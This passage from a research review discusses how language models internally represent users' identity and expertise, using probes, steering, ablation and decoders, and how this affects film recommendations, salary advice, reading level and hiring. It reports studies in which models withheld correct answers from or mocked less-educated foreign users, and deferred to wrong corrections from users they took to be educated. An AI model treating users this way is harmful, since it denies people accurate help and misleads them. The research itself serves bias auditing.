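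The indirect questions are a better test. The table gives, for selected cases, the share of answers that named only the stated group.

| Model | Stated identity | Stereotypes about | Neutral items | Stereotyped items | Stereotyped items with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Man | Women | 57% | 46% | 81% |
| Gemma | Non-binary | Women | 57% | 31% | 76% |
| Llama | Woman | Men | 59% | 54% | 87% |
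| Llama | Non-binary | Women | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Llama | Hispanic | Black people | 79% | 88% | 75% |
| OLMo | Woman | Men | 34% | 26% | 92% |
| OLMo | White | Asian people | 13% | 15% | 89% |

In most cases, steering made the models name the stated group far more often. The drop for Hispanic users might be another effect of the keyword count, since Llama sometimes answers them in Spanish.

The column for neutral items, however, shows that steering does more than undo the effect of the stereotypes. It pushes the answers well past where they stood in neutral conversations. OLMo names white people in about 13% of its answers to white users who never mention a stereotyped item, and in 89% after steering. The edit is more like a strong reminder of who the user is than the removal of a mistake. It would make things worse for someone who mentioned being a woman once and would rather the chatbot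 didn't dwell on it.

At the chosen steering strength of 200, Gemma writes a normal story about a man called Michael in his garden. At 500, the man sits in his "working son", and at even higher strengths Gemma repeats sentences about a son. "A son" is one of the phrases male users introduce themselves with in the training data, so the direction evidently carries some of that vocabulary, either alongside or instead of a more general representation of a man. The study had no random-direction control, but a random disturbance would be very unlikely to make three models name whichever group the experimenters had chosen.

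Steering towards the "no information" class was meant to help users who hadn't said who they were, but it mostly failed. With Llama it backfired, raising the share of answers that named Hispanic people from 34% to 42% after conversations with stereotypically Hispanic items. The probe learned this class from greetings without a self-description, which likely explains the failure. Steering towards it may only add the information that the user hasn't described themselves, which was already true of the user who likes miso soup and doesn't contradict what the model has inferred.

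### Matched conversations about films

Another approach is to measure what a cue adds to the activations and then remove it. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tried this with film recommendations in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*.

GPT-4o wrote several versions of each of 50 conversations. The subject of each assistant turn stays the same across versions. In a cued version, each of the user's five messages contains a cue, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, a piece of teenage slang or a question about playground games. The neutral version has filler in the same places. The cued and neutral versions never state who the user is, and all end with the same request for five films. The cues were of nine kinds: Black, Asian and White; male and female; and child, adolescent, adult and older adult. The five models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

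Two measures tracked how the recommendations changed. The first turns the plot summaries of the five films into a vector that represents their meaning, and takes one minus the cosine similarity between the cued and neutral vectors. This measures how far the recommendations moved, but not in which direction. The second is the share of films in the cued list that are associated with a group, minus the same share in the neutral list. GPT-4o tagged the films using written definitions, which count films by Spike Lee or Jordan Peele, for example, as Black-associated. A human annotator agreed with 93% of the tags for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age.

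The central quantity is the *activation contrast*, the difference between the model's activations in two matched conversations:

ΔA = A(cued conversation, request) − A(neutral conversation, request)

Here *A* is the activation at the last token of the request, when the model is about to name its first film. To compare contrasts across layers, the researchers divided the length of this vector by the length of the activation that the request produces on its own:

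s = ‖ΔA‖ / ‖A(request)‖

They selected the layers by *activation patching*, copying an activation from one run of the model into another. They ran the neutral conversation, replaced the activation at one layer with the one from the cued conversation, and measured how close the model's next-word predictions came to those of the cued run. If the predictions are 0.4 apart before the replacement and 0.1 apart after it, the layer scores 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. The correlations below use the average of *s* over the ten highest-scoring layers for each model and cue.

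Black cues and child cues changed the recommendations of all five models, and most other cues changed those of some. Across conversations, larger activation contrasts tended to accompany larger changes in recommendations. The highest correlation was 0.87, between the contrast for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B and the distance between film plots. For Black cues, the contrast's correlation with plot distance ranged from 0.49 to 0.82, and its correlation with the share of Black-associated films ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

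White cues had no significant effect on any model, and their correlations with plot distance never exceeded 0.34. The models may already treat the user in a neutral conversation as white, so a White cue adds no information. The White cues might also be weaker than the others. Asking each model to guess the user's race after the neutral conversation would help distinguish these explanations.

The correlations establish less about identity than their size suggests, because *s* is a length and measures only how much the activations differ, not what the difference is about. Replacing the filler with messages about gardening would also change both the activations and the recommended films, and both changes would probably grow with the number of gardening messages. The correlations do support the claim that these layers carry whatever in a cue alters the recommendations.

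### Two cues in one conversation

Real users give off several cues at once. To see how a model combines them, Yan and colleagues wrote conversations with two cues for one attribute and two for another, along with versions that kept only one of the pairs. If the cues simply added up inside the model, the contrast for the mixed conversation would equal the sum of the other two. The researchers looked for the weights α and β that came closest:

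v_AB ≈ αv_A + βv_B

For race and gender cues in Llama-3-8B, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, whereas exact addition would make both 1. Across all models and pairs of attributes, the weighted sum left a residual 30% to 42% as long as the mixed contrast. By Pythagoras's theorem, a residual 35% as long accounts for only about 12% of the squared length (0.35² ≈ 0.12). The effects of the two cues therefore largely add, though not exactly.

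The researchers also tried to rebuild a mixed contrast by adding single-cue contrasts from a *different* conversation with the same kinds of cue. The sum reproduced almost none of it, leaving a remainder that averaged about 90% of the mixed contrast's length. If every Black cue moved the activations mainly along one "Black user" direction, contrasts from another conversation should have done much better. Most of what a cue adds to the activations is evidently specific to that conversation. Some of it must be shared to explain the ablation results below, but the shared part is small.

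Two cues together had less effect on the recommendations than the sum of their separate effects. The shift in plots was 28% to 38% smaller than that sum. Yan and colleagues conclude that the cues' effects add up in the model's activations but combine to less than their sum in its behaviour.

The measure could produce some of this shortfall, because almost any rewording of a conversation changes a few of the films. Suppose this variation adds 0.1 to every distance and each cue has a real effect of 0.1. Each single-cue conversation then shifts by 0.2, which predicts 0.4 for the pair. But the mixed conversation includes the variation only once, so it shifts by 0.3, or 25% less than predicted, even though the real effects add up perfectly. A test on film tags, which subtracts the neutral conversation properly, also suggests that the effects add up. For the first attribute in each pair, the average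 departure from addition was −0.0007, practically zero.

### Removing the direction

For the ablation experiments, the researchers averaged the contrasts for an attribute over many conversations, took out any component along the other attribute in the pair, and scaled the result to length 1. They then edited the activations of three models at a few layers:

h′ = h − α(h · v̂)v̂

Setting α = 1 gives directional ablation, which removes the activation's component along the direction. The experiment used values up to α = 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large instead of removing it. For example, a projection of 2 becomes 0 at α = 1 and −8 at α = 5.

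The clearest results are for race cues in Qwen3-8B. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of films with any race tag. The random edit has the same size as the ablation at α = 1, and the last column gives the change under a prompt that tells the model to ignore the user's race.

| Cues in the conversation | Ablation, α = 1 | Random edit of equal size | Ablation, α = 5 | Prompt |
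|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and age | −5.9 | +0.9 | −12.8 | −4.9 |
| Race and gender | −1.9 | +0.5 | −9.2 | −4.4 |

A fall of 12.8 points is about two fewer race-tagged films across every three lists of five. The random edits didn't reduce these films, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit, not just on disturbing the model.

Yan and colleagues report that ablation had up to 9.2 times the effect of the prompt on Qwen3-8B. That figure is for age cues, measured by the distance between plots at α = 5. The table shows that ablation moved the recommendations by 0.055 and the prompt by 0.006, so the ratio is large mainly because the prompt had almost no effect. Plot distance also counts any movement away from the films that the cue would normally produce, including movement caused by general disturbance. The researchers found that a random edit of matched size causes some drift at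 α = 5, and they treat α = 1 as the cleaner causal test.

The strongest ablation reduced the share of race-tagged films about two to three times as much as the prompt did. At α = 1, ablation reduced it slightly more than the prompt in one case and less than half as much in the other. Results also varied between models. On Llama-3-8B, the prompt reduced the share of gender- and age-tagged films by 5 to 8 points, while ablation didn't reduce it at any strength tested. On Mistral-7B, the prompt sometimes increased the gender-tagged share, while ablation reduced it by as much as 16.9 points. These results aren't enough to predict whether ablation or prompting would work better on a new model.

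The edits did little damage to general knowledge. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points at α = 1 and 2.8 points at α = 5. Film recommendations changed much more. The edited lists overlapped with the originals by 76% to 89% at α = 1 and by only 39% to 59% at α = 5.

Ablating the direction for one attribute often affected the other attribute too. In seven of the 18 combinations of model, attribute pair and target, ablation significantly reduced films tagged for the target attribute, but it left the other attribute alone in only three of those seven. The best case was Mistral-7B with race and gender cues, where removing the gender direction reduced gender-tagged films by 16.9 points and changed race-tagged ones by 0.4. In Qwen3-8B, removing the gender direction from conversations with gender and age cues reduced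 gender-tagged films by only 3 points but age-tagged ones by 12.8. The researchers had already removed the overlap between the two average directions, so making two directions perpendicular isn't enough to separate their effects on behaviour.

### A topic or an identity?

The Harvard group's class direction may partly encode talk of yachts and wine, and a similar doubt applies here. When someone mentions a Kwanzaa celebration and the model suggests several films about Black Americans, it may have inferred that the user is Black. It may also just have continued the subject, as it might suggest Italian films to anyone after a conversation about Rome. Removing the activation contrast may therefore remove a topic without changing the model's representation of the user.

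Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two, and they don't claim that the model infers an identity before it changes its recommendations. They also didn't test whether a probe could still read the user's race after the ablation. Of the three things an experiment on a user model has to show, theirs establishes the change in behaviour, but not that the edit changed an estimate of the user. The contrasts also failed to carry over between conversations, which adds to the doubt because the user's race is supposed to be the same in all the conversations with Black cues, while the details users mention vary.

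How much this matters depends on how models respond to ordinary conversations, which rarely contain five stereotypes in a row. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took more than 34,000 real conversations between language models and people who had reported their own demographics. They added a question to the end of each, such as what starting salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor about certain symptoms, and had three models answer.

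Answers differed only slightly between demographic groups. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the furthest-apart groups averaged $342. Salaries recommended in individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. To find out what caused these larger differences, the researchers compared pairs of users. The table gives the average gap between the salaries Gemma 3 12B recommended to the two users in a pair.

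| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

A change of topic adds $173 to $194 to the gap, and a change of group adds $4 to $25. Most of the gap remains when topic and group are both the same, partly because the topics are broad, with only 22 clusters for this set of conversations. In a larger regression on conversations with 560 narrower topics, topics were the strongest predictors of Llama 3.1 8B's salary advice. The model recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job hunting.

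The models also had trouble working out who the users were. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to guess seven attributes with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Its guesses were more accurate than always choosing the most common answer for only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. Linear probes on two smaller models beat simple baselines but scored far below the dashboard's probes. A stronger model might well guess better, given what Claude Fable 5.2 can infer from a single anonymous review. But the differences in advice came from models of the kind that Yan's team edited, and an inferred identity can't easily explain the differences in those models.

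Topic and identity aren't independent, however. Younger users talk about job hunting more often, and the models recommend lower salaries after such conversations, so younger users get slightly worse advice even if the model hasn't inferred their age. Steering the model's estimate of age wouldn't correct this effect, because the advice is responding to the topic. When the researchers added topic to their regressions, the influence of demographic attributes fell by about 15% on average, so topic accounts for some of the difference between groups, but not most of it.

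Different cues for the same identity also have different effects. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed a user's age, gender or race to seven models in six ways. Four of these used a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model). The other two used a past conversation, written by either a person or a language model. They then asked 1,666 questions.

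Overall, the answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, mostly because a model that answers yes to a question under one cue will usually answer yes under another. But the differences between groups depended heavily on the cue. They were significant in 20 of 24 comparisons when users stated their identity, in 9 when the cue was a human-written conversation, and in 1 when it was a name in the system prompt. On two tasks, the direction of the effect reversed. One asked the models to judge who was at fault in personal disputes posted on Reddit. The models' agreement with Reddit's verdicts tended to be higher for Black users than for white users when the cue was past conversations, but it was lower when users stated their race.

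If every cue fed into a single estimate of the user's race, and only that estimate affected the answers, cues might differ in strength but shouldn't have opposite effects. Weeber and colleagues therefore suspect that models don't connect a person's conversation, or even their name, to the representation that an explicit statement activates. They didn't examine activations, but a check by Yan and colleagues is consistent with this. In one set of Mistral-7B conversations, ablating a race direction built from explicit statements had only about a seventh of the effect of ablating one built from cues (0.022 compared with 0.154, in plot distance). The difference was smaller in other models and conversations.

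Both editing studies therefore have a weakness. The 2025 directions come from statements like "I'm a man", which don't mention hobbies or foods, so the topic objection doesn't apply. But these directions may act mainly on the representation of what users say about themselves, which would explain why steering towards a stated identity worked so much better than steering away from an inferred one. The film directions come from the implicit cues one would want to remove, but they also capture topics.

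### Cues with no topic

Some cues have little or nothing to do with a message's topic. *What gives you away*, a study posted on LessWrong, started with 48 ordinary messages on subjects such as travel, cooking and health, and edited one feature at a time to make 520 pairs. It then measured how much each edit changed the readings of dashboard-style probes in Llama-3.2-3B.

Adding one emoji changed the probe's gender reading in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar raised the inferred level of education, and typos or missing punctuation tended to lower it. British spelling and expanded contractions had almost no effect. The same edits shifted probe readings in similar ways in three larger models. Style can therefore change a probe's reading even when the topic stays the same, so the probes don't respond to topic alone.

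It is less certain that the reading represents the *user*. The gender probe leans heavily towards "male". It gives a neutral message a 94% probability of "male", "As a dad of three" 99.6% and "As a mum of three" only about 50%. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, these are 2.75, 5.5 and 0, so the two phrases move the reading equally far from neutral in opposite directions. More worryingly, the probe rates "My husband and I" as more likely male (97%) than "My wife and I" (95%), although most people who write the first are women. The probe seems to respond partly to the male word itself rather than to what it implies about the speaker.

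In the study's one steering demonstration, a user asks how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. The probe's estimate is 88% male without an emoji. Adding one changes the estimate to 90% female, and the answer emphasizes anxiety and reassurance more. When the author kept the emoji but steered the activations back towards "male", the reassurance disappeared. The topic was turbulence throughout, so the steering can't have worked by removing the topic.

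This is a single, unusually strong example, in which the reading moved by about 4.2 in log-odds, compared with an average of 0.62 for an emoji. An emoji also makes a message sound more emotional, and the direction labelled "gender" may partly encode that tone. Steering towards "male" could then have removed the reassurance by making the conversation seem calmer, without changing the gender the model inferred. Repeating the test with random directions and with a direction for emotional tone would help rule this out.

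The film experiment needs pairs like the Rolls-Royce sentences, which keep the topic the same and change only whose it is. One user could be cooking for her family's Kwanzaa celebration and another for her neighbours'. If ablating a direction built from many such pairs still reduced the number of race-tagged films, the model would have to be using something about the user. If only the original directions produced the reduction, the edit was probably removing the topic of Kwanzaa.

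## Inferred expertise and the difficulty of answers

A chatbot has to account for how much its user knows to give good answers, but it can usually ignore the user's race. Someone who has never heard of a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) needs a different explanation than a working developer does. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents the user's expertise, then tested whether the user's gender, race or income shifts the activations along it.

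### A score for expertise

The direction comes from two sets of handwritten sentences that mention no profession. Those in the expert set resemble "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and those in the novice set resemble "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Fuentes and Mueller averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence, then subtracted the novice average from the expert average to get a vector *e*. A user's *expertise score* is the projection of the activation at the last token of the message onto this vector:

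E = h · e / ‖e‖

The scale of the score depends on the model. In one task it averaged about 67 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.17 in Llama-3-8B, so scores can be compared only within a model.

GPT-5 wrote 100 questions for each of 20 common occupations, phrased as people with 0 to 20 years of experience might ask them. The researchers added a sentence about the user to each question, such as "For reference, I'm a developer." They gave these prompts to instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B and collected five answers per question, or 10,000 for each kind of user.

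The first check paired each question with either the matching profession or three professions from unrelated fields. The matching profession scored higher almost every time. A developer is an expert on code but a layperson on carpentry, so the score must depend on how the job fits the question, not just on how impressive the job sounds. A simple association between the words for the job and those in the question could produce some of this effect.

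### Making answers harder and easier

To measure the difficulty of answers, Fuentes and Mueller averaged two standard readability formulas. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Dale–Chall score is higher for texts with longer sentences and more words that ten-year-olds tend not to know. On 64 documents that professionals had rewritten for three levels of English learner, the score averaged 8.8, 10.0 and 10.7.

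These formulas don't measure content, so a writer could raise the score just by replacing words like "use" with longer synonyms like "utilise". At 20 words per sentence, substitutions that raise the average from 1.5 to 1.7 syllables per word would raise the Flesch–Kincaid grade from 9.9 to 12.3. That alone would add 1.2 to the combined score, more than half the difference between the elementary and advanced documents.

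The steering edit adds α*e* to the activations at one middle layer. The researchers weighed changes in reading level against damage to the text, and chose α = 5 to push towards expertise and α = −5 to push away from it (−10 in Gemma-2-9B). Because *e* isn't scaled to length 1, α = 5 moves the activation by five times the average gap between the expert and novice sentences, which is probably further than any user's self-description would move it.

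Adding the vector raised the reading level of answers from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and subtracting it lowered the level, by amounts that varied between occupations. In one sample, a developer asks Llama what to include in a first pull request. Without steering, the model recommends a small, well-documented contribution. With the vector subtracted, it first explains what a pull request is, as it might for a beginner. With the vector added, it calls the first pull request "a significant milestone" and recommends a description that non-technical colleagues can follow. This answer is wordier than the unsteered one but no more technical. The samples from Gemma-2-2B match the intended steering even less well, since the model addresses the user as "a fellow developer" when steered towards novice and advises starting with the basics when steered towards expert.

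The study has no random-direction control. Adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects on reading level, but this doesn't replace a control, because steering along many other directions would also have opposite effects. In both models, the reading level moved the way the researchers had predicted, which is stronger evidence.

### Relevant and irrelevant facts about the user

Fuentes and Mueller call a fact about the user relevant if it should change a rational assessor's estimate of the user's expertise. Profession, education and whether the user is a child or an adult are relevant. They treat gender, race and income as irrelevant because these shouldn't change the estimate once profession and education are fixed. Some prompts gave only a demographic fact ("I'm a woman"), and others added the matching profession.

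Income is the doubtful case because it is some evidence of expertise even among people with the same job and degree. A well-paid developer, for example, is more likely to be a senior one. The prompts that gave only a demographic fact also did not specify profession or education. A model that scores high earners as more expert may therefore be making a reasonable guess, whether or not anyone wants it to act on that guess.

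The relevant facts mostly had the expected effect. Adults scored higher than children, and college graduates scored higher than people who never attended college, except in Gemma-2-2B. The scores also varied with the irrelevant facts, though not in line with the usual stereotypes. Gemma-2-2B gave white and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B scored Black and Hispanic women highest and white men considerably lower. Adding the profession narrowed the gaps between groups in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but often widened them in Gemma-2-9B.

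The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, except that the models wrote slightly but consistently harder text for Asian users. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the models have biases about race and gender that don't show in their answers. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The differences in expertise score by race and gender weren't statistically significant when all occupations were pooled. Some were significant within particular occupations, but with 20 occupations, three models and several demographic contrasts, some of these could easily have arisen by chance.

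Differences by income appeared both inside the models and in their answers, which were generally harder for users who said they had a high income. The obvious explanation, that the models infer that richer users are more expert and write accordingly, may not hold for Gemma-2-9B, which gave low-income users high expertise scores. If its answers were also harder for high-income users, the expertise score can't have caused that difference.

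The income gap in answers seems to arise late in training. Fuentes and Mueller compared the models with their *base* versions, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Instruction tuning raised expertise scores but mostly preserved the order of the groups. It also widened the differences in reading level by age and education, and introduced a difference by income. Models evidently learn at this stage to match the difficulty of their answers to the user, and writing simpler text for poorer people may be a side effect.

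### What an audit of outputs can miss

Many bias audits compare a model's outputs for different groups and pass it if they match. Equal reading levels are weak evidence of equal treatment, because a model can give two users equally difficult answers and still omit the best option from one user's answer. The difficulty of an answer is also a noisy sign of its intended reader. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) tested this by having models write for increasingly expert audiences. A measure of how much information the text contains moved in the right direction for only 32% of GPT-5.1's responses with one set of audience labels and 51% with another. Since a model told outright that its reader is more advanced may still not write a harder text, a modest internal difference between two groups could easily have no effect on reading level.

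A difference in activations can also be harmless. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied Mistral-7B as a simulator of survey respondents. Some of its internal representations of demographic groups matched real differences in opinion well, but the model didn't necessarily use them. The type of attribute represented most faithfully had no causal effect that survived statistical correction, while one of the least faithfully represented types had the clearest effect. An auditor who finds a faithful representation may therefore have found something the model doesn't use.

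Fuentes and Mueller looked for consequences in a hiring task. The models read 111 résumés for an IT job, each under names suggesting a Black or white man or woman, and answered "Yes" or "No" to hiring the candidate. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender. Neither did the candidates' expertise scores, so this task gives little support to the idea of a bias hidden behind fair decisions. It does show that decisions can change if something moves the activations far enough along the expertise direction:

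| Model | Hired, vector subtracted | Hired, no steering | Hired, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Fuentes and Mueller suggest that adversarial prompts or further training might bring latent biases to the surface, but they didn't test this.

Some biases that a simple audit misses appear in a model's outputs when a prompt hints at identity instead of stating it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, found that GPT-5 declined over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. When the model's saved notes about a user instead mentioned sports associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male occupation from a pair 83% of the time, and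 it did so less often when the sports were associated with women. (As with the film recommendations, the model may have been responding to the topic and not to an inferred gender.) *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), which tested 11 models, found that the open-weight ones showed over six times as much bias when a question only hinted at someone's identity as when it stated it.

Auditors should therefore test indirect cues and measure several kinds of outcome before concluding that a model is fair. If they have access to activations, they can use gaps in expertise scores to decide where to look. For example, if low-income accountants score unusually low, auditors should next check whether the model gives them worse tax advice.

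### When adapting becomes withholding

People like answers that fit what they know. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that estimates a user's expertise from the wording of a query and typing behaviour, then adjusts the answer. In a study with 40 participants, satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5.

Answering below a user's level is riskier than answering above it. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) analysed 25,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Users at every level tended to have a good experience when answers were at a proficient or expert level, and a worse one when answers were below their own level. By the paper's labels, Copilot's answers were above the user's level in 57% of conversations and below it in 4%. The link between answer level and experience is a correlation, and people who ask clearer questions may get answers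 that are both better and more expert. But the asymmetry makes sense, because someone who gets a simplified answer, like the user who was told there were no direct flights to Hawaii, may not know to ask for more.

Adapting an answer to a user's expertise can add something useful, such as a definition for a beginner, but it goes wrong when it changes which facts the user gets. Multiple-choice questions are a good test of this because the right option is the same for everybody. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) puts short user biographies before such questions. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, answered 95.6% of science questions correctly with no biography and 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian. For an Iranian with little education, it answered only 69.3% correctly, so it failed to answer many questions that it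 plainly could answer for other users. It also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography, and some of its refusals mocked the way they spoke.

GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed in the same comparison, while Llama 3's fell from 88.7% with no biography to 77.0% for the highly educated Iranian user and 66.0% for the one with little education. With American biographies, however, Llama 3 was more accurate for the less educated user (74.3%) than for the highly educated one (67.4%). In another test, with biographies based on those of real PhD students, Llama 3 scored about 90% for highly educated users and about 75% for less educated ones.

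Treating someone as an expert can also make answers worse. In *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, Llama-2-13B-chat solves a school arithmetic problem, and the user insists on a different answer without giving a reason. The author steered the model's estimate of the user's education, as the Harvard group had done, and also tested the reverse case, where the model was wrong and the user was right.

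| Condition | Accepts a wrong correction | Accepts a right correction | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards less educated | 39% | 64% | 25 |
| No steering | 62% | 86% | 24 |
| Steered towards more educated | 97% | 99.5% | 2.5 |

Steering of equal size in a random direction changed nothing. The last column shows that when the model deferred less to educated users, it told right corrections from wrong ones about as well as it did without steering, but when it deferred more, it almost stopped telling them apart. Some deference to educated users is still sensible, since they are more often right. With supposedly uneducated users, the problem was instead that the model rejected over a third of their valid corrections.

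### Expertise or difficulty?

The expertise direction might represent what the user knows, or only how difficult the coming text will be. Directions of the second kind do exist. In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model rewrite answers in an expert and an elementary style, then averaged the differences in activation over 200 such pairs. Both answers in a pair had the same prompt, so the vector contains no information about who was asking, yet the researchers could use it to control how expert a model's explanations sounded. Showing that Fuentes and Mueller's vector raises the reading level of answers therefore can't establish that it acts on a user model.

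Their hiring task is better evidence, because "Yes" is no harder to read than "No". Subtracting the vector halved Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate, and there is no obvious reason why it would if the vector only made prose more complex. The arithmetic experiment, which used a different vector, also suggests that steering changes more than complexity. Llama's replies became shorter when the author steered towards an educated user, and the main change was in whether the model gave in.

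But the hiring task concerns the candidate's competence, not the user's. The vector may represent competence in general, or something even less specific. Vectors that Fuentes and Mueller built for traits such as collaboration and adaptability point in similar directions to the expertise vector, and subtracting them also made Llama hire fewer people. The candidates Llama rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it hired. Pushing activations along the expertise direction can change Llama's decisions, but there is little sign that Llama normally uses this direction to make them.

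Adding the vector while the model writes could also make the model itself speak as an expert, because "I've studied this topic in depth for years" is a first-person sentence. In *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) built 29 vectors to steer models towards the expertise of particular roles.

Requests that separate the user's knowledge from the difficulty of the requested text would help to decide between these readings. For example, a surgeon might ask for a leaflet that a six-year-old can read before an operation. If the direction represents the user's expertise, the surgeon's message should score high, and steering further towards expertise should leave the leaflet simple. If it represents difficulty, the message should score low, and steering should make the leaflet harder to read. Having a parent ask for the same leaflet would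 change only what the user knows, keeping the topic and intended reader fixed.

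## Decoders that answer questions about the model's view of the user

Each steering direction described so far concerns one attribute, which the researchers had to choose in advance and illustrate with examples. A *decoder* is a second language model that receives the first model's activations and a question, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and answers in words. It is more flexible because the same decoder can answer questions about nationality, marital status and exercise habits, and sometimes about attributes that its training didn't cover.

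### How a decoder reads activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) named this task and proposed a way to train for it. The decoder learns from activations paired with questions and answers, much as other models learn to answer questions about images. The system prompts in the training conversations specify how the model should behave, for example that it should talk like a pirate, and the questions are about that behaviour.

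The experimenter first runs the model under study, the *subject model*, on a conversation and records its activation at each token of, say, the user's message. The decoder then gets a prompt that starts with a row of question marks, one for each recorded activation, followed by the actual question. While the decoder processes the question marks, the experimenter overwrites its activations at those positions with the recorded ones. The decoder never sees the conversation, so it has to answer from the activations alone. Training makes the correct answer more probable by maximising the average of

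log p(answer | question, activations)

The decoder usually starts as a copy of the subject model, so its layers can already partly interpret the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, contrasts trained decoders with methods such as Patchscopes, which insert activations into a model not trained on such input. The survey also lists generalization among LatentQA's unsolved problems, since a decoder may interpret activations accurately only when they resemble those it was trained on.

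### Revealed beliefs as training data

Training a decoder to answer questions about a model's view of the user requires examples with correct answers. These answers must match what the model believes about the user, which may differ from the user's true attributes. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit lab Transluce, derives these answers from the model's revealed beliefs, meaning what its responses presuppose about the user. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model recommends a renewal centre in Tokyo, its response presupposes that the user lives in Japan.

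To measure this, the researchers have the subject model answer a question several times. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each answer and picks the attribute value that it presupposes from a list that includes "none of the above". The judge repeats this with the options in different orders, and the researchers average its probabilities:

p(a) = average of p_judge(a) over answers and option orders

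The value with the highest average is the revealed belief.

The training set, *SynthSys*, covers 80 attributes with between 3 and 20 possible values each. Every example combines a system prompt that gives away the attribute ("The user is a mother of 2 children") with a user message whose answer should depend on it. Choi and colleagues kept an example only if the revealed belief matched the intended value and the system prompt had made that value more likely:

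p(a) > p_baseline(a) + 0.01

Here p_baseline is the probability when the system prompt is empty. Suppose the system prompt describes an American and p(USA) is 0.95. If the model assumes that everyone is American, so that the baseline is also 0.95, the example fails because the model would have given the same answer without the system prompt. The example passes if the system prompt describes someone in Japan, p(Japan) is 0.8, and the baseline is 0.02.

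About 79,000 of 399,000 examples passed the first check for Llama 3.1 8B, and about 110,000 of 422,000 passed for Llama 3.1 70B. Two stronger models then rechecked these examples and wrote questions and answers about each one to train the decoder.

The decoder reads only the activations for the user's message. In one example, the system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The question doesn't mention exercise, so the decoder can find the user's exercise habits only if the subject model has carried that information from the system prompt into those activations.

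Because the filter keeps only examples where the revealed belief matches the intended attribute, the decoder never trains on a model that is wrong about its user, or on one that represents an attribute without using it, as when someone's age has no bearing on their question. The system prompts also state the user's attributes outright or hint at them heavily, so the decoder learns mostly from information that the model hardly had to infer. The work on demographic cues suggests that models may represent a stated identity differently from an inferred one, so it matters how the decoder performs on ordinary conversations.

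### Reading held-out attributes and real conversations

Choi and colleagues set two requirements for a decoder. *Consistency* means that its answers match the subject model's revealed beliefs. *Control* means that editing the activations until the decoder's answer changes also changes the revealed belief to match. A decoder could meet the first requirement and fail the second if it read information that is only correlated with the subject model's representation of the user.

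To test consistency, the researchers trained decoders on 74 attributes and held out six: gender, age group, religious affiliation, geographic region, employment status and marital status. They also built *SelfDescribe*, a set of 4,000 stereotyped first-person descriptions. For example, a user might mention starting every day with kimchi stew. Each description ends with a request for a realistic Wikipedia infobox (the summary panel of a biography) about the user, which the model can fill in only by guessing who the user is. After filtering, about 2,600 descriptions remained for each model.

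The decoders for the 8B model mostly did at least as well as asking the model an open question about the attribute, even on attributes left out of their training. The exceptions were the SelfDescribe attributes other than gender. Asking the model a multiple-choice question also often worked well, so a decoder isn't always worth using. Decoders helped most with gender, which models may tend not to guess when asked.

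The most realistic test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and people who reported their demographics. Finding the model's revealed beliefs was harder here because the cues are subtle and the follow-up question can bias the answer. For example, when asked for a story about the user, the Llama models almost always wrote about a woman. Choi and colleagues found two requests that worked for gender in the 8B model, asking it to write an infobox or an obituary. They kept only the conversations in which both responses implied the same gender. They found no suitable requests for other attributes or for the 70B model.

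The 8B decoder's answers matched participants' self-reported gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. They matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. The decoder therefore tracked the model's belief about the user more closely than the user's reported gender, as a decoder of the user model should.

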